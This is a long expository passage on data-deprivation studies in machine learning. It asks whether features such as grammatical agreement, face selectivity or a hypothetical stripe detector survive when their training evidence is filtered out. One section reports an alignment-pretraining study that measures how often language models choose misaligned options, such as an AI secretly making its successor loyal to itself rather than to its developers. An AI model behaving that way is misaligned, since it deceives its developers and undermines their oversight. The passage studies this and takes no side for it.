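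Linguists face a similar problem in Chomsky's poverty-of-the-stimulus argument that children must have innate knowledge of grammar. As Yang and colleagues lay it out, the argument infers a built-in bias from children's reliable success, which depends on the premise that what children hear leaves the choice of rule open. The same reasoning applies to a filtered model. If R fits both agreement rules equally well, the choice between them must come from the learner, but if R contains sentences that fit only one rule, the choice could come from the data.

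Patil and colleagues' explanation can be checked for agreement. The filter that removes "A sketch of lights doesn't appear" leaves sentences like "Boys that aren't disturbing Natalie suffer", where the nearest noun is singular and the verb is plural. Another filter removes sentences with those relative clauses but leaves the ones with prepositional phrases. In both cases R still contains sentences that favour the right rule, so the explanation is plausible. It is much less secure for "at least" and "at most", where nobody has identified such sentences. Dai and colleagues later deleted the sentences they suspected were indirect evidence, and accuracy fell more than it did after a random deletion for all 15 phenomena. But they left the direct evidence in the text, so their result doesn't show what the filtered models relied on.

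Comparing the two designs doesn't settle the matter either. Their similar averages make it less likely that a quirk of transformers produced the result, but the designs differed widely on individual removals. Removing prepositional phrases from subjects lowered the LSTMs' scores by 23.2 points and the transformers' by only 7.9. Removing "ever" after "only" lowered the LSTMs' scores by 6.9 points and the transformers' by 29.3. Both designs learned from the same remaining sentences, so the learner clearly affected what survived.

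### Whether the constructions were really gone

Patil and colleagues deliberately wrote broad filters that sometimes remove harmless sentences, but a filter can only remove what the labelling program detects. Dai and colleagues, who reused the filters, expect little leakage but did not check a sample by hand.

In a larger experiment, Sindlinger and colleagues also filtered four grammatical phenomena from training texts of different sizes, up to 5.6 billion tokens. With 1.3 billion tokens or more, filtering reduced accuracy on three of the four to about chance or below. The exception was the rule that allows "There are few cars" but not "There are all cars". Filtering lowered accuracy on this rule by 23.2 points at 68 million tokens, but by only 9.6 at 130 million. The researchers suspect that their filter missed some examples, and add that the rule seems easy to learn.

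Leakage would fit this pattern, because a filter that misses a fixed percentage leaves more examples behind in a larger text. If it misses 200 sentences in 68 million tokens, it will miss about 16,000 in 5.6 billion. A model may need only a few hundred examples of an easy rule, so a filter that works well in a small experiment could fail in a large one. But the result comes from a single training run at each size, and nobody has counted the missed sentences.

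The losses on the other three phenomena also make the survival in the smaller study look less general. One possible reason for the difference is that the two groups defined direct evidence differently. For reflexive pronouns, Sindlinger and colleagues count simple sentences like "The boy hurt himself" as direct evidence, while Patil and colleagues left such sentences in the training text. Another possible reason is that a model that never learned a rule properly has little accuracy to lose. The transformers that Dai and colleagues retrained on the full text scored only 55% on sentences like "It's herself who Karen criticized" and 31% on polarity items in questions, so a small change in accuracy on those pairs doesn't show that anything survived.

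### Whether the same feature survived

Patil and colleagues measured only behaviour and left probes of the models' activations to future work. They therefore have to assume that a filtered model gets the pairs right for the same reason as the full model.

A model's accuracy might not change even if filtering replaced the real agreement rule with a simpler one. The model could choose "doesn't" in "A sketch of lights doesn't appear" by agreeing with the main noun of the subject, which is the real rule, or by agreeing with the first noun in the sentence. Both rules give the right answer for every sentence built to this pattern, but the first-noun rule fails on "In the sketch, the lights don't appear", where the first noun is singular and the subject is plural. The test pairs may not include enough sentences of this kind, since BLiMP generates its sentences from templates, and *Evaluating Neural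 Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) criticises the generated sentences for their low structural diversity.

Some of the behavioural results hint at a change. After filtering, the difference in log probability between the good and the bad sentence usually moved closer to zero, so the models became less confident even where they still chose correctly. Accuracy often held up because the original margin was larger than the drop. Patil and colleagues also checked whether models were most confident on the same pairs before and after filtering, and the correlation was consistently lower for transformers than for LSTMs. A transformer can therefore keep roughly the same average while the sentences it handles most confidently change. This would be expected if it had started to use a different cue, but it could also happen if the same cue became noisier.

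Looking inside the model would help, but a successful probe isn't enough. According to *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024), activity represents a feature only if it carries information about the feature, the model uses that information, and the activity can misrepresent the feature. Researchers test the last two conditions by changing the activations and checking the effect on the output. In one experiment, nudging an LSTM's activations towards the subject's correct grammatical number improved its choice of verb.

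The same review describes a small language model in which fewer than 100 internal features accounted for much of its behaviour on subject-verb agreement. The features it used for simple sentences overlapped substantially with those it used when a clause came between subject and verb. Researchers could look for this overlap in a filtered model. If a model trained without sentences like "A sketch of lights doesn't appear" handled them with the same features it used for "The sketch doesn't appear", that would be good evidence that the original feature had survived and would suggest how the model had generalized.

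### AlexNet without faces

Xu and colleagues looked inside their network and found that the behaviour had survived better than the feature. They used AlexNet, an image classifier with five convolutional layers, and removed images containing faces from its usual training set of about 1.28 million photographs. A face-detection program screened the images first. Two people then checked the rest for faces of humans and other primates, including those in cartoons and other artwork, and removed any image in which either of them saw one. Xu and colleagues also dropped the categories that had become too small, which left 662,619 images in 736 of the original 1,000 categories.

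In the first of two tests, they replaced the retrained network's final layers with a new classifier trained to recognise faces. The deprived network told faces from 204 kinds of object with 86.5% accuracy, compared with 93.9% for an ordinary AlexNet. It did slightly better than the ordinary network at telling 133 people apart, with 69.3% accuracy against 65.9%.

The network had not been trained on faces, but the classifier was trained on 33,250 photographs of the 133 people it had to distinguish. Its first layer alone had about 177 million weights (43,264 inputs times 4,096 outputs). A classifier that large could learn a lot about faces from any reasonably rich description of an image. Without the same test on an untrained network, it is hard to say how much of the 69.3% came from the network's own features.

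The second test avoids this problem. Xu and colleagues searched the fifth layer for face-selective channels. A channel is a group of units that apply the same filter across the picture, and it counted as face-selective if faces activated it significantly more than any of the 204 object categories did. They found two such channels in the deprived network and four in the ordinary one. Five more networks trained without faces each had one or two, so the result did not depend on one particular set of initial weights.

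However, one or two face-selective channels in the deprived networks are no reason to think that faces have a special status in these networks, because we should expect about that many if faces were just another category. The layer has 256 channels, and each must respond most strongly to some category. An even split among 205 categories would give each about 1.25 channels, or slightly fewer after the significance test.

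The face-selective channels in the deprived network were also less selective, responding on average only 1.29 times as strongly to faces as to the next-best category, compared with 3.63 times in the ordinary network. The ordinary network's channels responded more to upright faces than to inverted ones, which in humans is a sign that the brain processes the face as a whole. The deprived network showed no such difference, and its activation patterns for faces were more like those for bowling pins. Xu and colleagues conclude that the deprived network processed faces much as it processed objects.

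So the same behaviour depended on a different internal feature. Xu and colleagues suggest that this explains why the deprived network was slightly better at telling people apart. The ordinary network groups faces together and away from objects, which helps it recognise something as a face but makes faces look more alike. The deprived network spreads faces out among the objects, which makes them easier to tell from one another.

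Whether the feature survived therefore depends on how it is defined. A preference for faces over other things survived, but a strong and specific response to upright faces did not. The lack of faces in training may not fully explain this loss, because the ordinary AlexNet also trained on nearly twice as many images in more categories. Xu and colleagues did not train a comparison network with a similar number of random images removed.

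The definition of the feature also affects whether the screening removed all the direct evidence. The screening was careful, but it covered only the faces of humans and other primates, and the original thousand categories include more than a hundred breeds of dog. If the feature is the human face, dog faces are indirect evidence. If it is any arrangement of two eyes above a nose and mouth, many thousands of direct examples probably stayed in the training data.

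Xu and colleagues argue that a network has no genes and no processing biases specific to faces, so its face selectivity must have come from general experience of objects. The review of Sugita's monkeys, by contrast, took their preference for faces as a sign of something innate. Xu and colleagues suggest that a network trained on objects acquires features rich enough to represent faces, or any other natural object, in combination. They don't claim, as Patil and colleagues do for grammar, that particular examples in the remaining data carried evidence about the missing ones.

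That may be right, but a network without genes can still have a bias, because its architecture can favour faces without anyone intending it to. *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks* describes face-selective units in copies of AlexNet with random weights. Xu and colleagues cite a 2019 preprint on the same subject to support their choice of network and layer, but they don't report testing an untrained network themselves. Their experiment shows that a network can develop a mild preference for faces without human genes or photographs of human faces, which counts against the view that one or the other is necessary. However, it doesn't show how much of that preference was there before training.

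### How far survival should change anyone's mind

A feature's survival is only weak evidence for one explanation over the other, and Bayes' rule quantifies how weak. The rule updates the odds between two hypotheses by multiplying them by the ratio of the result's probability under the first to its probability under the second.

The following numbers are invented. Before deleting the zebra photographs, a researcher thinks there is a 60% chance that the stripe detector needs them, a 20% chance that the architecture is sufficient by itself, and a 20% chance that related photographs are sufficient but the architecture alone is not. If the detector needs zebras, she gives it a 5% chance of surviving, because it could survive only by some accident, such as a few overlooked zebras. If the architecture is sufficient, she puts the chance at 95%. If related photographs are sufficient, she puts it at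 90%, because there might be too few tigers. She then deletes the zebra photographs, and the detector survives.

| Explanation | Before the study | Probability of survival | After survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| The detector needs zebras | 60% | 0.05 | 7.5% |
| The architecture is sufficient | 20% | 0.95 | 47.5% |
| Related photographs are sufficient | 20% | 0.90 | 45% |

The experiment was worth doing because it made the leading explanation unlikely. But it barely helped decide between the other two. The odds in favour of the architecture rose from 1:1 to about 1.06:1 (0.95 / 0.90 ≈ 1.06).

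Repeating the experiment would hardly help. Even if every repeat counted as independent evidence, ten more survivals would bring the odds to only about 1.8 to 1. In practice they would shift the odds less, because the same tigers are in the data every time.

Suppose she finds a test that the detector would pass with probability 0.95 if the architecture is sufficient and 0.05 if the detector depends on related photographs. For instance, she might also remove the tigers, striped shirts and pedestrian crossings, then retrain. If the detector still appears, the odds in favour of the architecture rise by a factor of 19, to about 20 to 1. If it disappears, they fall by the same factor, leaving odds of about 18 to 1 in favour of the related photographs.

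The value of 0.05 is demanding because it assumes she has found nearly everything in R that could teach a network about striped coats. If she might easily have missed something, so that a detector built from related photographs would still pass half the time, passing multiplies the odds by only 1.9. Failing is informative only if the second deletion hasn't damaged the network in some more general way.

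The example also shows how researchers can disagree after seeing similar results. Someone who starts out thinking the architecture is four times as likely as the related photographs to explain the feature will favour the architecture by about 4.2 to 1 after seeing the feature survive. Someone who starts with the opposite view will still favour the related photographs by about 3.8 to 1. Each may feel that the experiment supported them, although they already had most of their confidence before it began.

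### Misaligned answers without text about AI

The same question arises in AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend. The internet contains many stories and articles about machines that deceive people or seize power, and a language model might learn to behave like the AI systems described in its training text. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens, with or without text about AI.

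Tice and colleagues filtered the text with a list of terms. They removed any document that contained certain names, such as "HAL 9000" or "OpenAI". They removed documents containing more general words, such as "robot", only if those documents also contained a word like "kills" or "deceives". The filter removed 9.30% of the documents in the main stage of training, and they replaced these with repeats of documents that had passed.

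The models then answered 4,174 questions, each with one aligned and one misaligned option. In one question, an AI designing its successor can make it faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own. On the questions based on articles and podcasts, the model trained on unfiltered text chose the misaligned option 45% of the time, and the one trained on filtered text 31%. On the questions based on a textbook, the rates were 40% and 22%.

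The drop suggests that text about AI contributes to misaligned answers, though the comparison includes only one training run of each kind. But the filtered model still gave many misaligned answers. Someone might think these show what a language model is like by nature, before it is trained on text about how AI systems behave.

The first difficulty is that some of those answers may be guesses, which don't show a tendency. With two options, a model that doesn't understand the question will choose the misaligned one half the time. If the filtered model guessed on 62% of the article questions and chose the aligned answer on the rest, it would give misaligned answers 31% of the time. Tice and colleagues noticed something similar on a set of personality tests, where the filtered model's answers stayed closer to chance. They suggest that it poorly understood how an AI system should behave.

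Ignorance can't be the whole explanation, though. If filtering had only made the model more ignorant, its score should have moved from 45% towards 50%, but it fell. The unfiltered model may have been closer to guessing. It showed the strongest tendency to favour an answer because of its position, which would pull its score towards 50% because Tice and colleagues presented every question in both orders. Part of the difference between the models may therefore be unrelated to alignment.

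The aligned answers also need explaining. The filtered model chose them 69% of the time on one set of questions and 78% on the other, though its training data included very little about AI of any kind. It may have applied what it had learned about honest and dishonest people. If so, it could also have learned some of its misaligned answers through indirect generalization, from text about people who lie to their employers or refuse to give up power.

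Some direct evidence may also have slipped through. Tice and colleagues tested the list on 230 documents they had collected about dangerous AI. It caught all of them, but it had been designed to catch those documents, so it probably does worse on the rest of the internet.

An architectural prior is the least likely source of answers this specific, because a transformer with random weights gives no meaningful answers about its successor. The architecture might still influence how a model generalizes from text about humans, but these results can't show whether it does.

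In another experiment, Tice and colleagues added invented documents about well-behaved AI systems to the filtered text, and the rate of misaligned answers fell to about 4%. This shows that training data can easily change the answers, but not that it produced them, because new data can also override a tendency that came from the learner. To test whether the model had generalized from people, researchers would also have to remove text about human deceit and ambition, including much history and fiction.

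## What follows when a feature is lost

If deleting the zebra photographs lowers the detector's score from 0.96 to 0.65, while deleting a random batch of the same size leaves it unchanged, it is natural to conclude that the original network learned its detector from the zebras.

The scores show only that this learner, given the other photographs, needed the zebra photographs to score well. To conclude more than that, the researcher has to assume that the zebras mattered because of what they showed about striped coats, and that a low score means the detector is missing. Lorenz doubted the equivalent assumptions about animals, because missing "building stones" or a missing signal could also explain an animal's failure.

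At least four other explanations could account for the low score, and each suggests a further test.

| Explanation | What it predicts | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The deletion removed an ingredient as well as the evidence. Perhaps only the zebra pictures had fine, sharp edges. | The score recovers once the network gets sharp edges from pictures without stripes. | Add pictures of printed text and retrain. |
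| The network has the feature but doesn't express it. | Some other readout responds to zebras and not to horses. | Probe the whole network, and run the same probe on an untrained one. |
| The measure is too strict. | The loss shrinks under a more graded measure. | Score the same two networks again in another way. |
| The network had too little related data to generalize. | The score rises as related data increase. | Add more tigers and striped shirts, but no zebras. |

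### When the filter removes the word itself

Sindlinger and colleagues reported the largest losses so far in filtered language models. They trained models of the GPT-2 type (a transformer design from 2019) on up to 5.6 billion tokens. The table gives their results at 5.6 billion tokens and the results of their two experiments on facts. The last column shows how many test items the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong.

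| What the test covers | What the filter removed | Full model | Filtered model | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexives: "The boy hurt *himself* / *herself*" | Reflexive pronouns, by spelling | 75.0% | 49.9% | 354 of 750 (47%) |
| Polarity items: "I'm *not playing* / *playing* anymore" | Polarity items, by spelling | 86.0% | 54.0% | 33 of 86 (38%) |
| Question words: "Which *girls ran* / *ran girls*?" | Questions with this structure | 58.7% | 44.5% | 191 of 587 (33%) |
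| Quantifiers: "There are *few* / *all* cars" | "There" sentences with a quantifier | 98.1% | 91.3% | 69 of 981 (7%) |
| Facts, same text | Sentences that mention the fact's names | 18.8% | 15.1% | 52 of 113 (46%) |
| Facts, Wikipedia | Sentences that mention the fact's names | 20.5% | 17.3% | 261 of 659 (40%) |

The two biggest drops in accuracy came from the two filters that matched words by their spelling. Sindlinger and colleagues first tried subtler filters for reflexives and polarity items, but manual checks showed that these missed too much. They then removed every sentence that contained one of the words, so the filtered models' training data never included "himself" or "themselves".

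A learner with a built-in rule that a reflexive must match the subject of its own clause would still fail this test, because nothing in the filtered text indicates that "themselves" is plural, or even that it is a reflexive. The loss shows that a model has to get its vocabulary from data, which nobody doubted, but it doesn't show where the rule comes from.

The filtered models' scores also look more like arbitrary preferences between unfamiliar words than a weakened rule. As the training text grew from 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens, their accuracy on reflexives was 61.7%, 56.9%, 30.5% and then 49.9%. At 30.5%, the model preferred the wrong pronoun in most pairs.

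Results on polarity items are an even clearer sign that the missing words affected the test. Sindlinger and colleagues first planned to use BLiMP's polarity items, but found that filtered models often outscored full models on them. At 130 million tokens, the filtered model scored 63.0% and the full model 47.3%. Some of these pairs contrast "Many skateboards also roll" with "Many skateboards ever roll". A model that has never seen "ever" assigns the second sentence a low probability, so it gets the right answer without having learned anything about polarity items. At 5.6 billion tokens, filtering lowered the score by only 0.3 points on this test, compared with 32 points on the test they used instead.

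To test whether the model failed because it lacked the word or because it lacked evidence for the rule, researchers could put the word back in sentences that show what kind of word it is but not how the rule works. For example, "They themselves agreed" shows that "themselves" is plural, but not which noun it refers to when it is the object of a verb. If the model then passed the reflexives test, the original failure would have come mostly from the missing word. If it still failed, the model probably also needed the deleted sentences to learn the rule.

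### Why a smaller study found smaller losses

Filtering lowered the scores of Patil and colleagues' models by only about five points on average. The obvious differences between the studies are the breadth of the filters, the amount of training and the kind of text.

For reflexives, the breadth of the filtering is the most convincing explanation. Both groups used the same set of BLiMP pairs, but Patil and colleagues removed only 0.01% of their sentences and kept simple ones with reflexives. Their models could therefore still learn what "himself" means and learn from simple examples of the rule.

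The other results of Sindlinger and colleagues fit this explanation, because the two filters that removed a construction and left its words elsewhere in the text lowered scores by only 14 and 7 points. However, in hand-labelled samples of 100 sentences each, the quantifier filter caught 78% of the sentences it should have removed, and the question filter caught 62%. The sentences they missed may partly explain why the drops were small.

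The large loss appeared only when the full model had enough text to learn the pattern. With 68 million tokens, close to the size of the smaller study's text, even the broad reflexive filter did no apparent harm, and accuracy rose by 3.6 points. But the full model scored only 58.1% at that size, so there was little accuracy to lose.

The models of Patil and colleagues were not necessarily as undertrained as those of Sindlinger and colleagues, who went through their text only once. Dai and colleagues copied Patil and colleagues' training recipe and got their best models after 14 to 17 passes. Studies with similar amounts of text can therefore differ greatly in how much they train their models.

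The training text may also have contributed by offering less indirect evidence about reflexives. Patent claims make up the largest part of the text in the grammar experiments, and they probably contain few sentences about people hurting or admiring themselves. The text's sentences are also longer, averaging 38.7 tokens compared with 24.3 in the Wikipedia text that Sindlinger and colleagues used for facts. But the choice of text can't explain why full and filtered models trained on the same corpus differed so much.

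Neither group applied the narrow filters to the 5.6-billion-token text. If the losses stayed small in that experiment, filter breadth would be the main explanation. If they grew, the smaller study would have overestimated how well models generalize from indirect evidence. For reflexives and polarity items, the missing words make filter breadth the more likely explanation.

### How the measure changes the size of a loss

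The contrast between grammar and facts is also smaller than it looks. As with Wikipedia, accuracy on facts dropped only slightly because many individual losses were partly offset by gains. On the text used for the grammar experiments, the filtered model got 52 of the full model's 113 correct facts wrong, and got 30 right that the full model had missed.

The proportion of correct answers lost on facts, 46%, is almost the same as for reflexives, but the loss is less severe. Guessing would still get half of the reflexive pairs right, so losing 47% of the correct answers there is close to losing everything. About half of the factual knowledge survived, since almost no facts can be answered correctly by guessing.

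Even that count may exaggerate the loss. Sindlinger and colleagues tested each fact in three wordings, such as "X was born in Y" and "The birthplace of X is Y", and counted it as known only if the model ranked the right answer first in all three. A model that got one wording wrong after filtering would count as having lost the fact, even if it still got the other two right.

The scoring of polarity items had a different problem. A sentence's score is the sum of the log probabilities of its words, so every extra word lowers it. "I'm not playing anymore" is longer than its ungrammatical version, so it starts at a disadvantage. That probably explains why the full model scored only 34% at 68 million tokens. We should therefore expect a model that knows nothing about polarity items to score below 50%.

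Dividing each score by the sentence's length shrinks the loss at 5.6 billion tokens from 32 points to 8, with the full model scoring 99% and the filtered model 91%. But this correction goes too far. It also gives the filtered model a score of 75% at 68 million tokens, even though that model has never seen a polarity item, and Sindlinger and colleagues regard such passes as spurious.

A better measure would ask how much "not" raises the probability of "anymore":

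log p("anymore" | "I'm not playing") − log p("anymore" | "I'm playing").

The length of the rest of the sentence doesn't affect this difference. For a model that has never seen "anymore", both probabilities should be tiny and about equal, so the measure would show a loss. The missing word would still be enough to explain that loss.

The question-word result has a simpler weakness. The full model scored only 58.7%, so it is doubtful that it had learned the pattern, and the fall to 44.5% may not mean that it lost anything. This fits a broader tendency in Dai and colleagues' results, where deleting indirect evidence usually lowered scores most on the phenomena the models had learned least well. One exception was polarity items with "only", on which their models scored 82%, but deleting the indirect evidence lowered that score by 42 points more than a random deletion did.

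### A silent output can hide a feature

A model may also contain a feature that its output doesn't show. In *Hidden, Not Deleted*, Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) studied this in an autoencoder, a network trained to compress its input and then reconstruct it. Their autoencoder compressed 16 features into four numbers. They set up two of the features, A and B, to change those numbers in exactly opposite directions.

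After training the network normally, they trained it to keep its output for B close to zero while holding the compressing half of the network fixed. They then compared inputs with and without B, using the same pairwise score as in the zebra experiment. Across 100 networks, the average score was 0.505, which is about chance, so B seemed to be gone from the output alone.

They then restored one number in each network, the constant added just before the output for B, to its earlier value, and the score rose to 0.815. The networks had still been computing something useful about B, but the result was too low to activate the output.

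A stronger output is not enough to show that a feature has returned. When Samanta and colleagues removed the sign from the hidden signal, the output for B grew, but it grew more when the input contained only A. The score fell to 0.159, far worse than chance. A researcher who gets a retrained network to respond to zebras should therefore check that horses don't produce the same response.

When the compressing half could change as well, restoring the constant no longer helped, and a simple linear probe scored only 0.511. A more flexible probe, built from decision trees, still scored 0.722, so the linear probe had missed some information. But a small amount of noise in the compressed numbers reduced the flexible probe's score to 0.502, which makes it a stretch to say that the feature had survived.

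These networks had learned B before the researchers suppressed it, whereas a network in a rearing study never sees the direct evidence. In an experiment closer to a rearing study, they continued training the suppressed networks on the other 15 features, with B always absent from the input. The weights that carried B into the network didn't change, because an input of zero gives those weights a gradient of zero. The flexible probe scored 0.927, about the same as before suppression, while the linear probe's score dropped from 0.867 to 0.702.

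Training without B thus left the information in place but made it harder to extract with a simple probe. We shouldn't expect the same protection in an image classifier, where images of zebras and horses pass through the same weights, which training on horses keeps changing. Still, the researcher should try more than one kind of probe before concluding that the stripe detector is lost.

### When there is too little related data

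If a model fails only because it has too few related examples, giving it more should help. Oba, Oseki and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?* They added invented words to a 16-million-word Wikipedia text, so that a model could learn about those words only from the added examples. They then trained a small transformer on this text, varying the number of examples and how directly they related to the test.

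For instance, the model might have to choose between "wug has devoted herself" and "wug has devoted himself". The training text contained one of three kinds of example, between 0 and 100 times:

- **Direct:** "wug has devoted herself", which is identical to the correct answer.
- **Lexically indirect:** "wug is painting herself", which has the same structure but different words.
- **Syntactically indirect:** "wug judges her work", which reveals the gender in a different structure.

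Direct examples generally helped in all seven phenomena tested. Lexically indirect examples helped more slowly, and only in about half of them. Syntactically indirect examples rarely helped, however many there were.

In one case, more examples made the model worse at recognizing that a verb takes an object. The sentence "every lion hunts what no prey can wug" shows a human reader that "wug" takes an object, because "what" is its object. But "wug" is also the last word in the sentence. The more of these sentences the model saw, the less often it preferred "some trees wugged the car" to "some trees wugged". It had apparently learned that nothing follows "wug". A shortage of data can't explain this failure, because the model generalized incorrectly from the data it had.

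Some of the other failures are explained by a missing plural ending. Oba and colleagues wrote the invented words as artificial tags, which had no "-s" even when the sentence treated them as plural. When they added "-s" to the plural tags, accuracy on pairs like "this wug" and "these wug" rose from 47.0% to 80.5%, before the model had seen any examples of the new word. With pronounceable made-up words instead of tags, accuracy was about 90%. The model already had an agreement rule that it could apply to new words, but it couldn't identify which words were plural without the ending.

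The experiment also differs from a filtering study because the rest of the text still contained plenty of direct evidence about how reflexives and verbs work with ordinary words. Oba and colleagues tested whether a model can work out the properties of one new word from a few sentences. A model might do this badly and still learn a general rule from indirect evidence spread across millions of sentences.

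Renduchintala and Bhatia (2026), in *Heterogeneity in Formal Linguistic Competence of Language Models*, tested whether adding direct evidence can fix a failure. They took the nine sets of BLiMP pairs on which a GPT-2 model trained on 100 million tokens scored below chance. For each set, they replaced 1% of the training text with documents written by another language model to include the relevant construction, which added about 3,000 examples. A control model got the same amount of artificial text without a targeted construction.

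Accuracy improved on eight of the nine sets. On sentences like "It's herself who Karen criticized", it rose from 37.2% to 78.9%. Training on only 30 examples raised it to 72.3%. By comparison, training on 100 times as much ordinary web text left it at 36.2%.

Renduchintala and Bhatia conclude that the main obstacle was scarce data, not the architecture. Their results show that this architecture can learn most of these patterns, but two of the eight sets stayed below chance. The control text alone moved one score by almost 11 points, so the smaller gains are less secure. The added sentences also followed the same templates as the test pairs, so a model could pass the "herself" test by learning that such sentences end with a verb, without learning what "herself" refers to.

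The ninth set, which didn't improve, tests reflexives after a relative clause. The model scored 49.0% before the addition and 46.0% after it. The architecture is clearly capable of better than chance, so it doesn't explain this failure on its own. The full model of Sindlinger and colleagues, which had almost the same architecture, scored 74.7% on the same pairs after 1.3 billion tokens of ordinary text, although the corpora and training settings differed.

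Small additions like these could also help to interpret a loss. After deleting 2,000 zebra photographs, a researcher could put back 20 of them and retrain. If the detector returned almost fully, the deprived network must already have been close to developing it, because of the learner, the related photographs or both. If the detector returned only after 1,500 were put back, it probably depended much more on the zebra photographs.

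### Why loss doesn't rule out the architecture

A rearing study changes only the data, so losing a feature can't show how much the learner contributed to it. Measuring that requires training different learners on the same data. Suppose a researcher trains a network without small filters on all one million photographs, including the zebras, and its best detector scores only 0.70. That would mean the filters contributed a lot to the original score of 0.96, even though deleting the zebras reduced it to 0.65.

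Renduchintala and Bhatia reasonably treat the improvement from 30 examples of "herself" as evidence against an architectural limit. But 30 sentences fit many rules, and a model that picks a useful one so quickly must have some basis for preferring it. Even though the model needed the examples, they may not be the only source of the feature, because that basis could be the architecture, the rest of the text or both.

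The architecture might supply a feature that training then destroys. If the untrained network already had a weak stripe detector, training on a million photographs without zebras could repurpose those weights, and the final network would lack the detector. The researcher can check this by measuring the feature's score at intervals during training. A score that starts high and falls suggests that training removed the feature, whereas the feature probably never formed if the score stays low throughout.

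Linguists have a view similar to Lorenz's that failures prove little. *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* quotes Warstadt and Bowman's claim that positive results from models mean more than negative ones, because a failure shows only that a particular model failed for some reason. The paper objects that success can be just as inconclusive, since the model may have passed the test in an unintended way. This is a good objection, and the skateboard sentences illustrate it.

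A well-controlled loss can also show more than the claim implies. Researchers can keep the relevant words in the text, score the model in several ways and check that its other abilities are intact. Dai and colleagues did a check of the last kind. Deleting the sentences they had identified as indirect evidence for one phenomenon lowered accuracy on it by a median of 11.4 points, while deleting those for a different phenomenon lowered accuracy on the first by only 0.3, so general damage to the model can't explain the loss.

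Even then, the deleted sentences needn't be the feature's only source. For five phenomena, Dai and colleagues could compare deleting 60,000 sentences of indirect evidence with deleting the same amount of direct evidence. Deleting the indirect evidence lowered accuracy more, which shows that a model can lose much of a feature even with every direct example of it still in the training data. The comparison doesn't show that indirect evidence is more valuable in general, because they had chosen the indirect sentences for their estimated influence and the direct ones at random.

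## What an architectural prior is and how to test for one

To measure how much an architecture contributes to a feature, a researcher needs a more exact definition of the architectural prior.

An architecture maps each setting of its weights to a function from inputs to outputs. Many settings give almost the same function, and some functions correspond to far more settings than others. Randomly drawn weights therefore give the common functions often and the rare ones almost never. This uneven distribution over functions is the architectural prior. Similarly, picking points on a disc by random angle and random distance from the centre puts more of them near the middle than picking random horizontal and vertical positions.

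An architecture can favour a feature in two ways:

- **Before training:** P(feature) is high, so many networks with random weights already have it.
- **Given the data:** P(feature | the network fits R) is high, so the feature is common among the random networks that happen to perform well on the training data.

Stripe detectors might be rare among all random networks but common among those that classify the photographs correctly. The architecture would then favour stripe detectors even though an untrained network seldom has one.

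Teney, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Redshift*, examined such priors directly. They built small networks that take two numbers and return one, set the weights at random, and plotted the output as brightness across a square. Networks with ReLU, a common rule that replaces negative activations with zero, almost always produced smooth pictures, regardless of depth or weight size. With some other rules, such as a sine wave, the pictures became much more intricate as the weights grew. One architecture, designed to have no bias toward either slow or rapid variation, produced pictures that looked like static. A bias toward simple functions therefore depends on a network's components and isn't a general property of neural networks.

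### How small filters favour local features

Convolutional networks have the best-understood architectural prior. Suppose a layer takes a greyscale picture 32 pixels square and produces an output of the same size. In a fully connected layer, every output unit has its own weight for every pixel, which makes 1,024 × 1,024 = 1,048,576 weights. A convolutional layer with a single 3 × 3 filter has nine. At each position (i, j) it computes

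y(i, j) = Σ w(a, b) · x(i + a, j + b), where a and b each take the values −1, 0 and 1.

A fully connected layer could compute the same function as the convolutional layer if the weight between each unit and every pixel more than one step away were zero, and the nine remaining weights were the same at every position. The convolutional layer always meets these conditions, but a fully connected layer with random weights practically never would.

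Without long-distance connections, a unit in this layer can respond only to something inside its own small patch, such as an edge, a corner or a spot. Suppose each of the filter's three rows has the weights 0.5, 0.1 and −0.6. On an evenly bright patch, the weights cancel and the response is 0. If the left two columns are bright (1) and the right column is dark (0), the response is 3 × 0.6 = 1.8. If the top two rows are bright and the bottom row is dark, the response is 0 again, so this filter detects vertical edges. A random filter is rarely this selective, but it nearly always responds more to edges at some angles than at others, so a convolutional network has crude edge detectors before it is trained on any images.

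Using the same weights everywhere means that if the picture moves one pixel to the right, the whole pattern of responses also moves one pixel to the right, except at the borders. A filter trained to detect stripes in the top left corner therefore detects them everywhere else too. A fully connected network would have to learn to detect stripes separately in each place.

Receptive fields grow with depth whatever the weights are. With 3 × 3 filters, a unit in the second layer depends on a patch of 5 × 5 pixels, and a unit in the third layer on 7 × 7. Many convolutional networks also use pooling, which merges neighbouring responses and so discards some information about exact position.

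All this makes a detector for repeated edges easy to build, but none of it indicates that zebras have striped coats and horses don't.

### Other sources of a preference

Parts of the learner other than its architecture can also push a network towards one solution. *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias* (Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) uses "inductive bias" for everything other than the data that influences what a network learns. The architectural prior is one part of this bias.

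The initial weights can hide most of the difference between architectures. Bencomo and colleagues tested four architectures on handwritten characters. Each network saw five examples of each of 20 unfamiliar characters and then had to classify new examples, so guessing would be right 5% of the time. Some networks started from random weights, and others started from weights the researchers had already adjusted on many similar tasks. This procedure, called meta-learning, also tuned how far each weight moved during training.

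| Architecture | Random start | Start learned from 30 alphabets | Start learned from ancient alphabets only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 73.6% | 94.9% | 89.8% |
| Fully connected | 28.5% | 75.3% | 60.1% |
| Transformer | 11.9% | 89.6% | 55.4% |
| LSTM | 8.3% | 26.0% | 10.7% |

The convolutional network beat the transformer by 62 percentage points from a random start, but by only 5 points from the best learned start. When the learned start came from a narrower set of alphabets, the gap was 34 points, so the small filters still helped where earlier experience was less relevant.

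Learned initial weights also carry information from the data that produced them. If the zebra researcher started with a network that someone else had trained on ordinary photographs, zebras in those photographs could influence her results even after she deleted every zebra picture from her own training set. Random initial weights avoid this problem, though their scale can still affect training.

The format of the input can matter too. In another task, Bencomo and colleagues presented the same objects either as pictures or as four binary digits for colour, shape, size and pattern. After ten examples, LSTMs with random initial weights reached 81.8% from the pictures and 85.9% from the digits. The researchers also cut pictures into 4 × 4 pixel squares before giving them to the transformers, as is usual with this design. This groups neighbouring pixels before the network computes anything, so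 even a transformer gets some help with local structure.

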